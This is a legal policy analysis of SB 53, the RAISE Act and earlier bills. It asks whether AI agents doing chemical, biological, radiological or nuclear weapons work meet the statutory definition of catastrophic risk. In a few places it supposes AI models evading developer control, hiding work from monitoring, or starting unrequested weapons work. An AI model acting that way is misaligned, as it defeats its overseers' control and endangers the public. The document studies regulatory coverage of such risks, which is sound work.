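# AI agents and weapons under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: expert-level assistance and conduct without human oversight

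## What the two laws say

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Both rely on the term "catastrophic risk", which they define by listing three things a model might do: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; carry out a cyberattack or one of a few crimes with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. If a person sets an AI agent to work on a weapon, the first item may apply because the agent is helping someone, and the second may apply because the agent may work for hours with nobody watching. Some agents may not fit any of the three items.

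An agent is an AI model that is connected to tools and pursues a goal by taking actions, not only by answering questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a weapon gets text back, and must then understand the text, judge it and do the work. An agent can do some of that work itself. Its user may give it a task and check or correct it along the way (a directed agent), or may leave it to work alone (an unattended agent).

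California's legislators had evidence of this difference. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, took its description of agents from the International AI Safety Report. Agents make plans, adapt over many steps, create files, act on the web and delegate tasks to other agents, "with little to no human oversight". But the committee's example for biological weapons was a classroom exercise in which students questioned chatbots, and its example for chemical weapons was a drug-discovery system that researchers had altered. Cyberattacks were the only plainly hostile use in its list of what people had tried with agents. The analysis presented the evidence about weapons and the evidence about agents a few pages apart and did not connect them.

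Neither statute uses the word "agent". Both define an "artificial intelligence model" as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", which is broad enough to cover agents as well as chatbots. Where agents belong in the definition of catastrophic risk remains an open question.

### The definition, part by part

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law, contains the full definition of catastrophic risk, which begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". A catastrophic risk can therefore exist even if nobody is ever harmed. The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". On an ordinary reading, the developer must be able to anticipate the danger, and the danger must be large enough to matter.

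A catastrophic risk must come from a frontier developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to, and it counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These laws place no duties on the person who misuses an agent, who is subject to ordinary criminal law. The misuse matters because the developer made the model available, and the statutory definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to combine with their own software. A weapons agent that an outside company builds on a frontier model is therefore still a possible catastrophic risk arising from the developer's deployment of the model.

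The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a weaker requirement than causing it. A person who makes a weapon and releases it is the main cause of the harm that follows, but the model that helped can still have contributed materially. Help that made no real difference would not count. The statute gives no test for how much help is material, so the cases in between leave a good deal of room for argument.

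A risk meets the harm threshold if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or if damaged and lost property could cost over $1 billion. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value does not count. Summaries tend to shorten this threshold. The committee's own synopsis, for example, refers to "more than 50 deaths", although serious injuries count equally.

All of this harm must arise from "a single incident". If a model helps ten unrelated people and each injures 20 others, the model has contributed to 200 injuries, but no single incident exceeds the threshold. The statute does not define "incident", so releases in several cities on one day might count as one incident or several.

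The phrase is also hard to apply to weapons. The incident has to involve a model "providing" assistance, but help with a weapon will often come weeks or months before the weapon harms anyone. If the incident were only the moment of release, the item on weapons would cover almost nothing except help given at that moment, and the mention of a weapon's "creation" would add very little. The sensible reading is that one incident can extend from the help to the harm.

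The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things, here called prongs:

- The assistance prong: "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.
- The autonomous-conduct prong: "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct is a cyberattack or, had a human done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense).
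- The evasion prong: "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The three prongs apply different tests. The assistance prong covers help with weapons, whether or not a human is supervising the model. The autonomous-conduct prong applies when a model commits one of a short list of acts without human supervision, and building a weapon is not on the list. The evasion prong depends only on whether the model has escaped the control of the people responsible for it, regardless of the subject or the crime. One incident can fall under two or all three prongs, but a dangerous agent could also fall under none.

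In SB 53's findings, the legislature refers to "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". These concerns, roughly one for each prong, hint at what it had in mind. An agent doing weapons work for a person could fall under any one or more of them.

Three exclusions narrow the definition. The public-information exclusion removes risks from information that a model outputs if much the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, the statutes' term for a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion refers to information, and it is harder to say how far it covers an agent's actions. Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as authorized work at a federal laboratory. It does not mention state or foreign governments.

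The last exclusion covers harm from a model "in combination with other software", but only where the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Although every agent combines a model with other software, the developer of a weapons agent could seldom rely on this exclusion, because the model usually chooses the steps and the tools carry them out. The exclusion mostly repeats the causation requirement from the opening of the definition.

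### The same definition in New York

New York's wording, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), matches California's clause for clause, with only typographical differences, such as "fifty people" where California uses the numeral. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also treats the two definitions as the same. A conclusion about an agent under one state's law should therefore hold under the other's, at least until courts or regulators interpret the wording differently.

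New York's threshold was originally 100 people. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) announced the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. Three months later, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed and replaced the whole article. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Readers can still come across the repealed text. The legal database Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, for example, opens with a definition of "appropriate redactions", which the current section does not contain. Any summary that gives New York a 100-person threshold, even one from a law firm, describes the repealed text.

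Summaries of the current text can also contain errors. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the autonomous-conduct prong as covering conduct with "no human oversight". The statutory phrase is "no meaningful human oversight". Without "meaningful", a token glance by a human would take an agent outside the prong. Wiley's summary also omits extortion and adds to the evasion prong a condition about "materially increased catastrophic risk", which belongs to the statute's separate definition of reportable incidents.

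Illinois adopted the same wording in July 2026. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same threshold, prongs and exclusions. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

### What turns on the definition

Neither law bans a model because it falls under a prong of the definition, or requires the developer to withdraw it. The definition determines what developers must assess, publish and report, and which false statements they are prohibited from making.

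The central document is the frontier AI framework, which every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests models against them, and what it does when a model crosses one. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models. The company largely chooses the contents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that California's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The framework has legal force because a large developer that departs from it can be penalized. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three state laws, defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

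The other duties are similar in both states, but the deadlines and dollar amounts differ. In the table, a "critical safety incident" means any of four kinds of event listed in the statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives California's starting date.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
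| Frontier AI framework | Large developers; yearly review | Same, but "in detail" |
| Transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Same |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Large developers, normally every three months, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
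| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same |
| Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Unlawful for all frontier developers, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same |
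| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No such duty | Large developers, every two years; up to $1,000 for each day without one |
| Maximum civil penalty for the other duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table's last row, and only large developers have to pay them. A frontier developer with less revenue must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but faces no civil penalty under either law if it doesn't. The sums are modest, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue line. Both states started at $10 million. California lowered the amount while the bill was still in the legislature, and New York lowered it by amending the law after it was signed, as Morrison Foerster notes.

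California also protects some whistleblowers, which New York's act does not. Employees whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the company may not retaliate. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk separately for this purpose, with the same three prongs but with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". Such an employee at a frontier developer could therefore raise a concern about a weapons agent that runs on one of the company's smaller models, even though the publication and reporting duties would not apply to that model.

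All three prongs lead to the same duties. If an agent's weapons work falls under both the assistance prong and the autonomous-conduct prong, the developer still has only one catastrophic risk to assess, publish and manage, and the penalties are no higher. Because the prongs overlap, two companies may file the same danger under different headings, but the public and the state still learn of it.

For an agent that does weapons work, whether any prong fits matters much more than which one fits best. If none fits, the core of each law would not apply, however many people the agent put in danger. The developer could leave the case out of its framework and out of the assessments it summarizes for the public. The main rule against false statements would not cover a misleading statement about the case, because the statement would not be about "catastrophic risk". Some duties would still apply. For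 example, two of the four kinds of reportable incident do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, and a company remains bound by whatever its framework promises beyond the legal minimum.

A gap of this sort would not close quickly. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's new office has wider powers. It can make rules and require further reports, and from 2028 its annual report must include any changes it recommends to the law. But a rule implementing the statute could hardly add a fourth prong to the legislature's definition, so in both states closing a real gap would probably require a new bill.

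## How earlier bills drew the line

Before legislators in California and New York settled on the present definition, they wrote broader ones that more clearly covered an agent that does weapons work for a person. Those drafts already contain much of the language that a new bill might need. The table compares five texts: SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024; S. 6953-B, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025; SB 53 as it stood in July 2025; SB 53 as enacted that September; and the replacement text of the RAISE Act that New York adopted in March 2026. Each text has a clause on weapons and a clause on crimes that a model commits with little or no human involvement.

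| Text | Weapons wording | Autonomy wording | Crimes covered | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon, with mass casualties | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence; soliciting or aiding one | On critical infrastructure, including by giving "precise instructions"; no autonomy test |
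| S. 6953-B (June 2025) | "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon | "no meaningful human intervention" | Same range, under New York's penal law | No separate item |
| SB 53 (July 2025) | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon | "limited human intervention" | Extortion, theft, any "serious or violent felony" | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack"; no autonomy test |
| SB 53 as enacted (September 2025) | Same as July | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Only if the autonomy wording also fits |
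| RAISE Act as replaced (March 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 as enacted | Same as SB 53 as enacted | Same as SB 53 as enacted |

### SB 1047 and New York's first version

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "critical harm" to include the creation or use of a CBRN weapon resulting in mass casualties, if an AI model covered by the bill had caused or "materially enabled" it. The weapons clause did not specify what the model had to do, so a chatbot that explained a difficult step and an agent that ran most of the project would both have counted if their contribution was material. Material help would have counted even if it fell short of what an expert could provide. The clause did require mass casualties, with no alternative for property damage. A weapon that made a city district unusable but injured few people would have had to qualify under the bill's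 catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

SB 1047 also came closer than any later text to mentioning AI agents. Its definition of "post-training modification" included "providing the model with access to tools or data", and such access is most of what makes a model an agent. Before training a model, a developer would have had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of these modifications. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act mentions access to tools.

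In June 2024, the crimes clause of SB 1047 applied to a model "autonomously engaging in conduct" that would be a serious or violent felony, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). By late August, the clause covered almost any deliberate or reckless crime and could apply with more human involvement.

New York's S. 6953-B had a similar weapons clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. One route to such harm was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon. This clause would also have applied regardless of whether the model advised or acted, how skilled its help was, or whether an agent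 was directed or unattended.

The other route was a model's own conduct with "no meaningful human intervention", if that conduct would be a crime under the penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. S. 6953-B expressly included aiding or soliciting such a crime. If an agent helped a person with a weapon but worked alone for long stretches, its unsupervised help could have amounted to aiding a crime, even if the person released the weapon. The agent would then have fallen under both clauses. The current laws list four crimes and do not mention aiding. That omission may matter less than it seems, because in both states someone who intentionally helps with a murder can be guilty of the murder itself.

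The bill limited some of this breadth through a rule on causation. When "an intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A person who releases a weapon that an agent helped to make is an intervening human actor. If the agent releases the weapon itself, nobody intervenes at that point, so the rule would probably not have applied. New York's legislature therefore distinguished between a model that helps and a model that acts in the rule on causation, not in the weapons clause.

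The 2026 replacement removed this rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the resulting standard as broad and "expert-level assistance" as a relatively high standard. New York therefore made the weapons clause harder to satisfy, but also made it easier to prove the link to the developer. If a person releases a weapon after getting expert-level help from an agent, the developer can no longer argue that the release was an improbable consequence of its activities, although the risk must still be foreseeable.

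Both earlier bills would also have required developers to report some events before anyone was harmed. One was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. Under S. 6953-B, a developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state if an agent with an ordinary research task had started weapons work that nobody wanted. A directed agent would not fit that description, because it does what its user requests. But S. 6953-B also listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which could have covered a user who broke the developer's rules to get weapons work done. By contrast, three of the four kinds of reportable incident in the current laws require actual harm.

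Both older bills would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a broad definition of critical harm could have kept a company from releasing its product. The current laws only require developers to assess, publish and report. Keeping the broad wording would have burdened developers much less under these laws, but legislators narrowed it anyway.

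### What SB 53 lost in the summer of 2025

In July 2025, SB 53 still had a separate term, "dangerous capability", for the capacity to provide expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon, conduct or assist in a cyberattack, commit certain crimes with limited human intervention, or evade control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists these capabilities in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on July 16.

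The weapons clause already had its final wording, which was narrower than in the older bills. It applied only if the model provided expert-level assistance. "Release" had also replaced "use", although it suits a pathogen or a gas better than a nuclear device. The other clauses still covered much of what the weapons clause might miss, but legislators narrowed those clauses in early September.

The July text covered a model's help with a cyberattack, however closely a person supervised the model. The enacted version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. CBRN weapons are now the only subject on which the bill covers a model that helps a person who is supervising it.

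Lawyers could also use the July wording to argue that the drafters meant the weapons clause to leave out a model that does the work itself, because they wrote "conduct or assist" for cyberattacks but only "assistance" for weapons. This would have mattered little in July, when the crimes clause covered a model that used such a weapon with limited human intervention. The crimes clause has since been shortened, so the argument matters more now.

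Suppose a user gives an agent a week-long task, reads its progress notes each evening and corrects it once. The agent would have met the July test for autonomy because human intervention was limited. Under the enacted text, the developer could argue that reading the notes was oversight and that the correction was intervention. Either would take the agent outside the prong if it was "meaningful", a word whose sense is open to dispute. The longer list of nouns makes the prong narrower because meaningful human involvement of any listed kind excludes the agent. The final phrase combines the list from SB 1047 with the "no meaningful" of New York's S. 6953-B.

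The list of crimes kept extortion and theft but replaced any "serious or violent felony" with murder and assault. California law defines "violent felony" in Penal Code section 667.5. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Violent Offenses Defined*, a copy of that section, lists 23 entries, including arson, kidnapping and most felonies in which the defendant inflicts great bodily injury. The last entry is a violation of section 11418(b) or (c). According to Counsel Stack's *California § 11418*, subdivision (b) sets a sentence of life in prison for using a weapon of mass destruction against another person in a form that may cause widespread, disabling illness or injury. The state's definition of such weapons, also on Counsel Stack, includes chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological agents.

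The July text therefore contained an overlap by reference. An agent's use of a CBRN weapon with limited human intervention would have been a violent felony if a human had done it, and the same incident could also have involved expert-level assistance to the person behind it.

The overlap did not clearly extend to making a weapon. Section 11418(a) punishes making or possessing a weapon of mass destruction with 4, 8 or 12 years in prison, but it is not on the list of violent felonies. An agent that built a weapon and handed it over may still have been covered through conspiracy. *Tier2 Crimes*, a list of offenses from the California Department of Social Services, includes conspiracy to violate section 11418(b) or (c) among serious and violent felonies. If the agent is treated as a human, as the clause required, knowingly building a weapon for someone who plans to use it looks much like conspiracy.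 SB 1047 would not have needed the conspiracy argument, because making the weapon is itself a Penal Code crime and SB 1047's crimes clause was not limited to the most serious crimes.

The enacted text mentions neither violent felonies nor weapons of mass destruction. Some of the overlap remains, because an unsupervised agent that releases a weapon and kills people has done what would be murder if a human did it. If the victims survive, the crime would at least be assault. The clearest loss is coverage of agents that act under light supervision. The short list also omits damage to property. An attack that contaminates $1 billion worth of buildings and injures nobody is not murder or assault, and usually not theft or extortion, so it would have to fit the assistance prong or the evasion prong. S. 6953-B, which referred to the whole penal law, would also have covered it as a crime.

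Under the July text, the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Only "single incident" remains, although the longer phrase suits weapons work better. If a group worked with an agent for months and then released a weapon in three cities over several weeks, that would plainly be one scheme, but a developer could argue that it was three incidents, each of which must exceed the harm threshold.

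However, the drafters lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, so the final text covers some smaller attacks that the July text did not. They also added exclusions, including one for public information. SB 1047 had excluded only information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources, so information that only a specialist could find would still have counted. The enacted exclusion does not include the "ordinary person" qualifier, and S. 6953-B had no public-information exclusion.

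### The reasons on record

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of the bill's votes and amendments, shows that legislators amended the bill three times after July 8, on July 17, September 2 and September 5. The Assembly passed it on September 12, and the Senate accepted the changes on September 13. Legislators had eight days between the last amendment and the last vote, which helps explain why they commented so little on the definition.

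The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns". The committee listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes and gave the merging of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" as the example. It gave no separate reason for the new autonomy wording or the shorter list of crimes.

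Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said at the September 11 hearing that the floor amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders, including the governor's administration, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the last round addressed "good faith concerns about large developers" and brought the bill closer to the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. Encode also said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported. Neither Wiener nor Billen explained at the hearing why the bill no longer covered agents under limited supervision or help with cyberattacks.

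The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill in a joint September letter, which the committee reprinted in part. They objected mainly to the revenue threshold, the reports on internal use, the whistleblower rules and the penalties. Their closest request to the subject of weapons agents was for the bill to say that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The legislature did not add that limit. The letter responds to the bill as amended on September 5, so it is poor evidence of what the groups had asked for in July.

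Newsom's objections to SB 1047 do not explain the change either. In the passages of his veto message that the committee quoted, he criticized the bill for focusing on the largest models and ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He did not object there to the definition of critical harm.

The committee explained why the three prongs exist. Newsom's expert group had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. That is a good reason for the term "expert-level" and the public-information exclusion. The committee's reason for the autonomous-conduct prong was that models can operate with "minimal or no human prompting". This fits the July text better than the September one, because minimal prompting is close to limited intervention, and an agent that needs only one prompt may still have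 someone watching it.

Wiener's own examples are also broader than the final text. When Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked about the worst scenario, Wiener mentioned "models that want to create nuclear, chemical, biological, radiological weapons" and models that make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid. Creating a weapon goes beyond assistance, and making it easier to attack the grid is assistance with a cyberattack, which the amended bill no longer covered unless the model acted unsupervised. His answer suggests that he did not think the amendments removed these cases, though an answer given on the spot is weak evidence of what a statute means.

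New York's legislature left less evidence of its reasoning. The findings in S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), the bill that replaced the original act, closely follow California's but omit California's examples of catastrophic risk. New York probably adopted its new definition to match California's, which is how Morrison Foerster presented the amendments.

### Who can revise or interpret the prongs

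None of the California texts let a state agency rewrite the list of dangers. Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a "covered model". Under the July version of SB 53, the attorney general could have updated the definition of a "large developer". The enacted law replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, limited to the definitions of models and developers. The committee expected that the department might consider a model's capabilities as well as its computing power. The department could, for example, propose that a smaller model with strong biological skills count as a frontier model.

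In California, interpretation will fall mainly to the attorney general, who alone can sue for civil penalties, and then to the courts. Developers will have to interpret the law before either does, because a company that reports a critical safety incident must explain why the event qualifies. If it relies on harm from a catastrophic risk, it must also decide which prong applies. The public may learn little from these reports, because they are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services includes only anonymized, aggregated information in its yearly report.

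New York's new office has broader power to make rules. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), section 1429 of the act, allows the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". That wording would cover a rule defining expert-level assistance or meaningful supervision, but not one adding a crime to the list.

Section 1429 also lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency", and this power is not limited to catastrophic risk. The office could perhaps require large developers to describe how they handle agents that do weapons work, including agents that no prong covers. Section 1429 ties the power to "the underlying purpose of this article", and a developer might object that such a requirement goes beyond that purpose. That objection would be difficult to make because the legislature's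 intent, as stated in the findings in S. 8828, is to create more transparency.

The office can make recommendations about the definition of catastrophic risk in its yearly report, but California's Department of Technology cannot do so in its own recommendations. Because the two states' definitions match, a New York rule on "assistance" or "meaningful" could influence how California's attorney general and courts read those words, though it would not bind them.

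## A person directs an agent through a weapons task

Suppose a person wants a chemical weapon but lacks the training to make one, and gives the goal to an agent running on a frontier model. The agent divides the project into stages, does the skilled design work, plans the order of the steps, and reports at the end of each stage. The person reads the reports, asks for changes, and approves each main step before the agent continues.

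In this base case, the agent's work is as good as a specialist's, and much of it is not available from public sources. The user would release the weapon, and a single release could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The developer could have foreseen that someone would use its model this way. Later cases change one of these facts at a time.

The autonomous-conduct prong does not apply here. It requires "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and this user provides all three. The user's intentions make no difference, because the text refers to a "human" without requiring that human to be law-abiding or to work for the developer. A supervisor who wants the attack to succeed is still a supervisor. (How much attention "meaningful" oversight takes is a separate dispute, which an AI-run espionage campaign raised in 2025.)

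The evasion prong doesn't apply either, because the agent does what its user asks. If the user tricked the agent into ignoring the developer's ban on weapons work, then the user evaded the developer's control, and the prong covers only evasion by the model. The prong could apply if the agent hid its work from the developer's monitoring.

The user's guilt does not take the case outside the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires only that the developer's activity contribute materially to the harm. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does preserve a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, so a developer could still argue that the user is to blame.

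That leaves the assistance prong. The agent's work is expert-level by assumption, so the question is whether it is also "assistance", a word neither statute defines.

### The advice-only reading

A developer that wanted to leave such agents out of its framework could argue that "assistance" means telling someone how to do something. On that reading, the prong would cover a model that explains and recommends, but not one that performs the work.

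The public-information exclusion gives this argument some support, but it is a poor guide to the meaning of one word in one prong because it applies to all three. It would cover a published description of a software flaw as readily as a published fact about chemistry. The support comes from the exclusion's wording, which refers only to "information that a frontier model outputs". The developer could say that the legislature excluded only information because it had no other kind of help in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used similar terms in September 2025, when it described the exemption as covering "information outputted by the model".

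A better argument rests on the verbs. The enacted text uses "providing" for a model's assistance with weapons but "engaging in conduct" for a model's crimes, and courts often presume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things. The July 2025 draft's wording for cyberattacks, "conduct or assist", supports the same distinction.

But this contrast is between committing an attack and helping with one, not between acts and words. A programmer who writes malicious code for someone else to launch has assisted in a cyberattack by making something. "Assist" in the July draft must have covered that work, and nothing suggests that "assistance" had a narrower meaning in the weapons clause just above it. At most, the verbs support excluding a model that carries out the whole project, on the ground that it is no longer assisting. That limit would not affect the base case, where the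 user runs the project.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave examples of both advice and design. The classroom exercise with chatbots was about advice, but the altered drug-discovery system generated thousands of candidate chemical agents, according to the committee's July analysis. In the July synopsis, the committee also warned that a frontier model could "design the next pandemic". A synopsis is weak evidence of what a statute means, but this one does not suggest that the committee was worried only about advice.

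Even if a court accepted the advice-only reading, the developer would gain less than it might expect, because most of the work in the base case would probably still count as advice. That work reaches the user as documents, such as a design, a schedule or a list of things to obtain, and the user relies on them much as a client relies on a consultant's report. The reading would exclude only the steps the agent carries out itself, such as placing orders, corresponding with sellers or operating equipment.

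It would also be hard to apply. A language model produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions, so the same instruction can be advice that a user follows or an act that the software executes. A developer could hardly divide its risk assessment between advice and acts, because the model's capability is the same in both situations and the outside company that builds the agent may decide which tools to connect.

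### The acts-included reading

In ordinary speech, assistance includes acts as well as advice. A laboratory assistant, for example, prepares samples. The statutory phrase is "assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon, and a person can take part in either without giving advice.

Other parts of the definition fit this meaning. In the text in AGORA's archive, the prongs list things that a frontier model might be "doing". The definition of an AI model refers to outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments", which establishes that a model can act within the meaning of the statute, but not that every such act is "assistance". The July draft already defined a model in these words, so the drafters did not add them to settle this issue.

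The exclusion for harm caused "in combination with other software" does not apply when the model contributed materially to the harm. The legislature therefore meant the definition to cover some harm that a model does through other software, such as when an agent orders supplies or runs equipment.

The public-information exclusion also fits the broader reading. If assistance consisted only of information, the drafters could have excluded publicly available "assistance". They excluded only information, so assistance may include other kinds of output. Both this inference and the opposite one are modest, because the exclusion was not written for the assistance prong alone.

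The strongest reason to reject the advice-only reading is that it would cover a model that explains a difficult step but not an agent that performs it, although the agent removes the greater obstacle. Someone using the agent needs much less skill than someone who has to understand an explanation and carry it out. SB 53's findings express concern about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses" of AI, and do not distinguish between users who want instructions and users who want the work done.

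A court would need a clear textual reason to accept that result, and the text contains none. The acts-included reading is therefore much stronger in the base case.

### Comparison with federal law on material support

Federal criminal law has long used a similar phrase. Section 2339A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to provide "material support or resources" while knowing or intending that they will be used to prepare or carry out any of many listed offenses, including the federal crimes on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear materials. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or life if anyone dies.

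"Material support" includes "expert advice or assistance", which the section defines as "advice or assistance derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". It lists "training" separately and defines it as teaching a specific skill. Congress thus used separate terms for teaching, advice and assistance, and "assistance" would add nothing if it meant only advice. A human chemist who did the agent's work in the base case, knowing what the user wanted, would very probably be guilty under this section, whether the chemist wrote instructions or prepared the materials.

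Courts have applied the phrase to both words and acts. In 2010, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the ban on giving "expert advice or assistance" to designated terrorist groups, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The activities at issue included teaching a group how to apply for relief.

The clearest case about acts involved Rafiq Sabir, an emergency physician licensed in New York. In 2005 he met an undercover FBI agent posing as an al Qaeda recruiter. Sabir agreed to treat wounded fighters in Saudi Arabia, supplied telephone numbers in code and swore an oath to the group. A jury convicted him under section 2339B, a related law that borrows the definitions in section 2339A, and he received a 300-month sentence. In *United States v. Sabir*, Judge Reena Raggi (2011), writing for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit,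 held that a physician's medical expertise was plainly specialized knowledge and rejected Sabir's argument that the ban on expert assistance was too vague to apply to him.

Treating a wound is an act, and an explanation of how to do it would be of little use to the patient. The base case is similar, because the user wants the agent's skill and has no wish to learn it. But Sabir's case is not a direct precedent, even for the federal phrase. Sabir did not argue that assistance means only advice, and Raggi upheld his conviction for attempt because he had offered himself as "personnel", another form of material support.

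A more recent decision, the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Ullah* (2026), deals with the connection between a helper and the person or group he serves. Akayed Ullah set off a pipe bomb in a Manhattan subway tunnel in 2017 after watching Islamic State videos, but he had no contact with the group. Two of the three judges reversed his material support conviction, but not his other convictions or his life sentences. They held that providing "personnel" or a "service" to a terrorist group requires coordination with the group or direction by it.

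The agent in the base case would easily pass this test, since it takes its goal from the user and waits for approval at each stage. SB 53 may not require such a close connection. The Second Circuit relied partly on the federal requirement that support go "to" a foreign terrorist organization, but SB 53's assistance prong does not say who must receive the help.

The federal comparison has limits. The committee's July and September lists of existing law contain only California provisions, so they provide no evidence that the drafters borrowed the federal phrase. Unlike SB 53, the federal law also has a catch-all covering any "service", so a prosecutor can often win without proving that an act was "assistance".

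The two laws also treat knowledge differently, so the comparison helps show which kinds of help count but is little guide to the state of mind required. A human helper commits the federal offense only if he or she knows how others will use the support or intends that use. The assistance prong has no requirement about what the model knows. If the user disguised the project as pesticide research, a human chemist who believed the story would not be guilty under section 2339A, but an agent that did the same work would still have provided assistance in creating a weapon.

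A developer could try to use the federal cases in its own defense. As Raggi recounts, the Supreme Court in *Humanitarian Law Project* found the federal terms clear enough partly because Congress had defined them and required knowledge. SB 53 neither defines "assistance" nor requires knowledge, so a developer might argue that it had no fair notice that the word covered acts. It might also cite the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Both arguments are weaker against a law with civil penalties. Raggi noted that fair notice does not require "meticulous specificity" even in criminal cases, and an agent that designs a chemical weapon for its user is close to a central example of what the prong describes.

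### When the agent does nearly all the work

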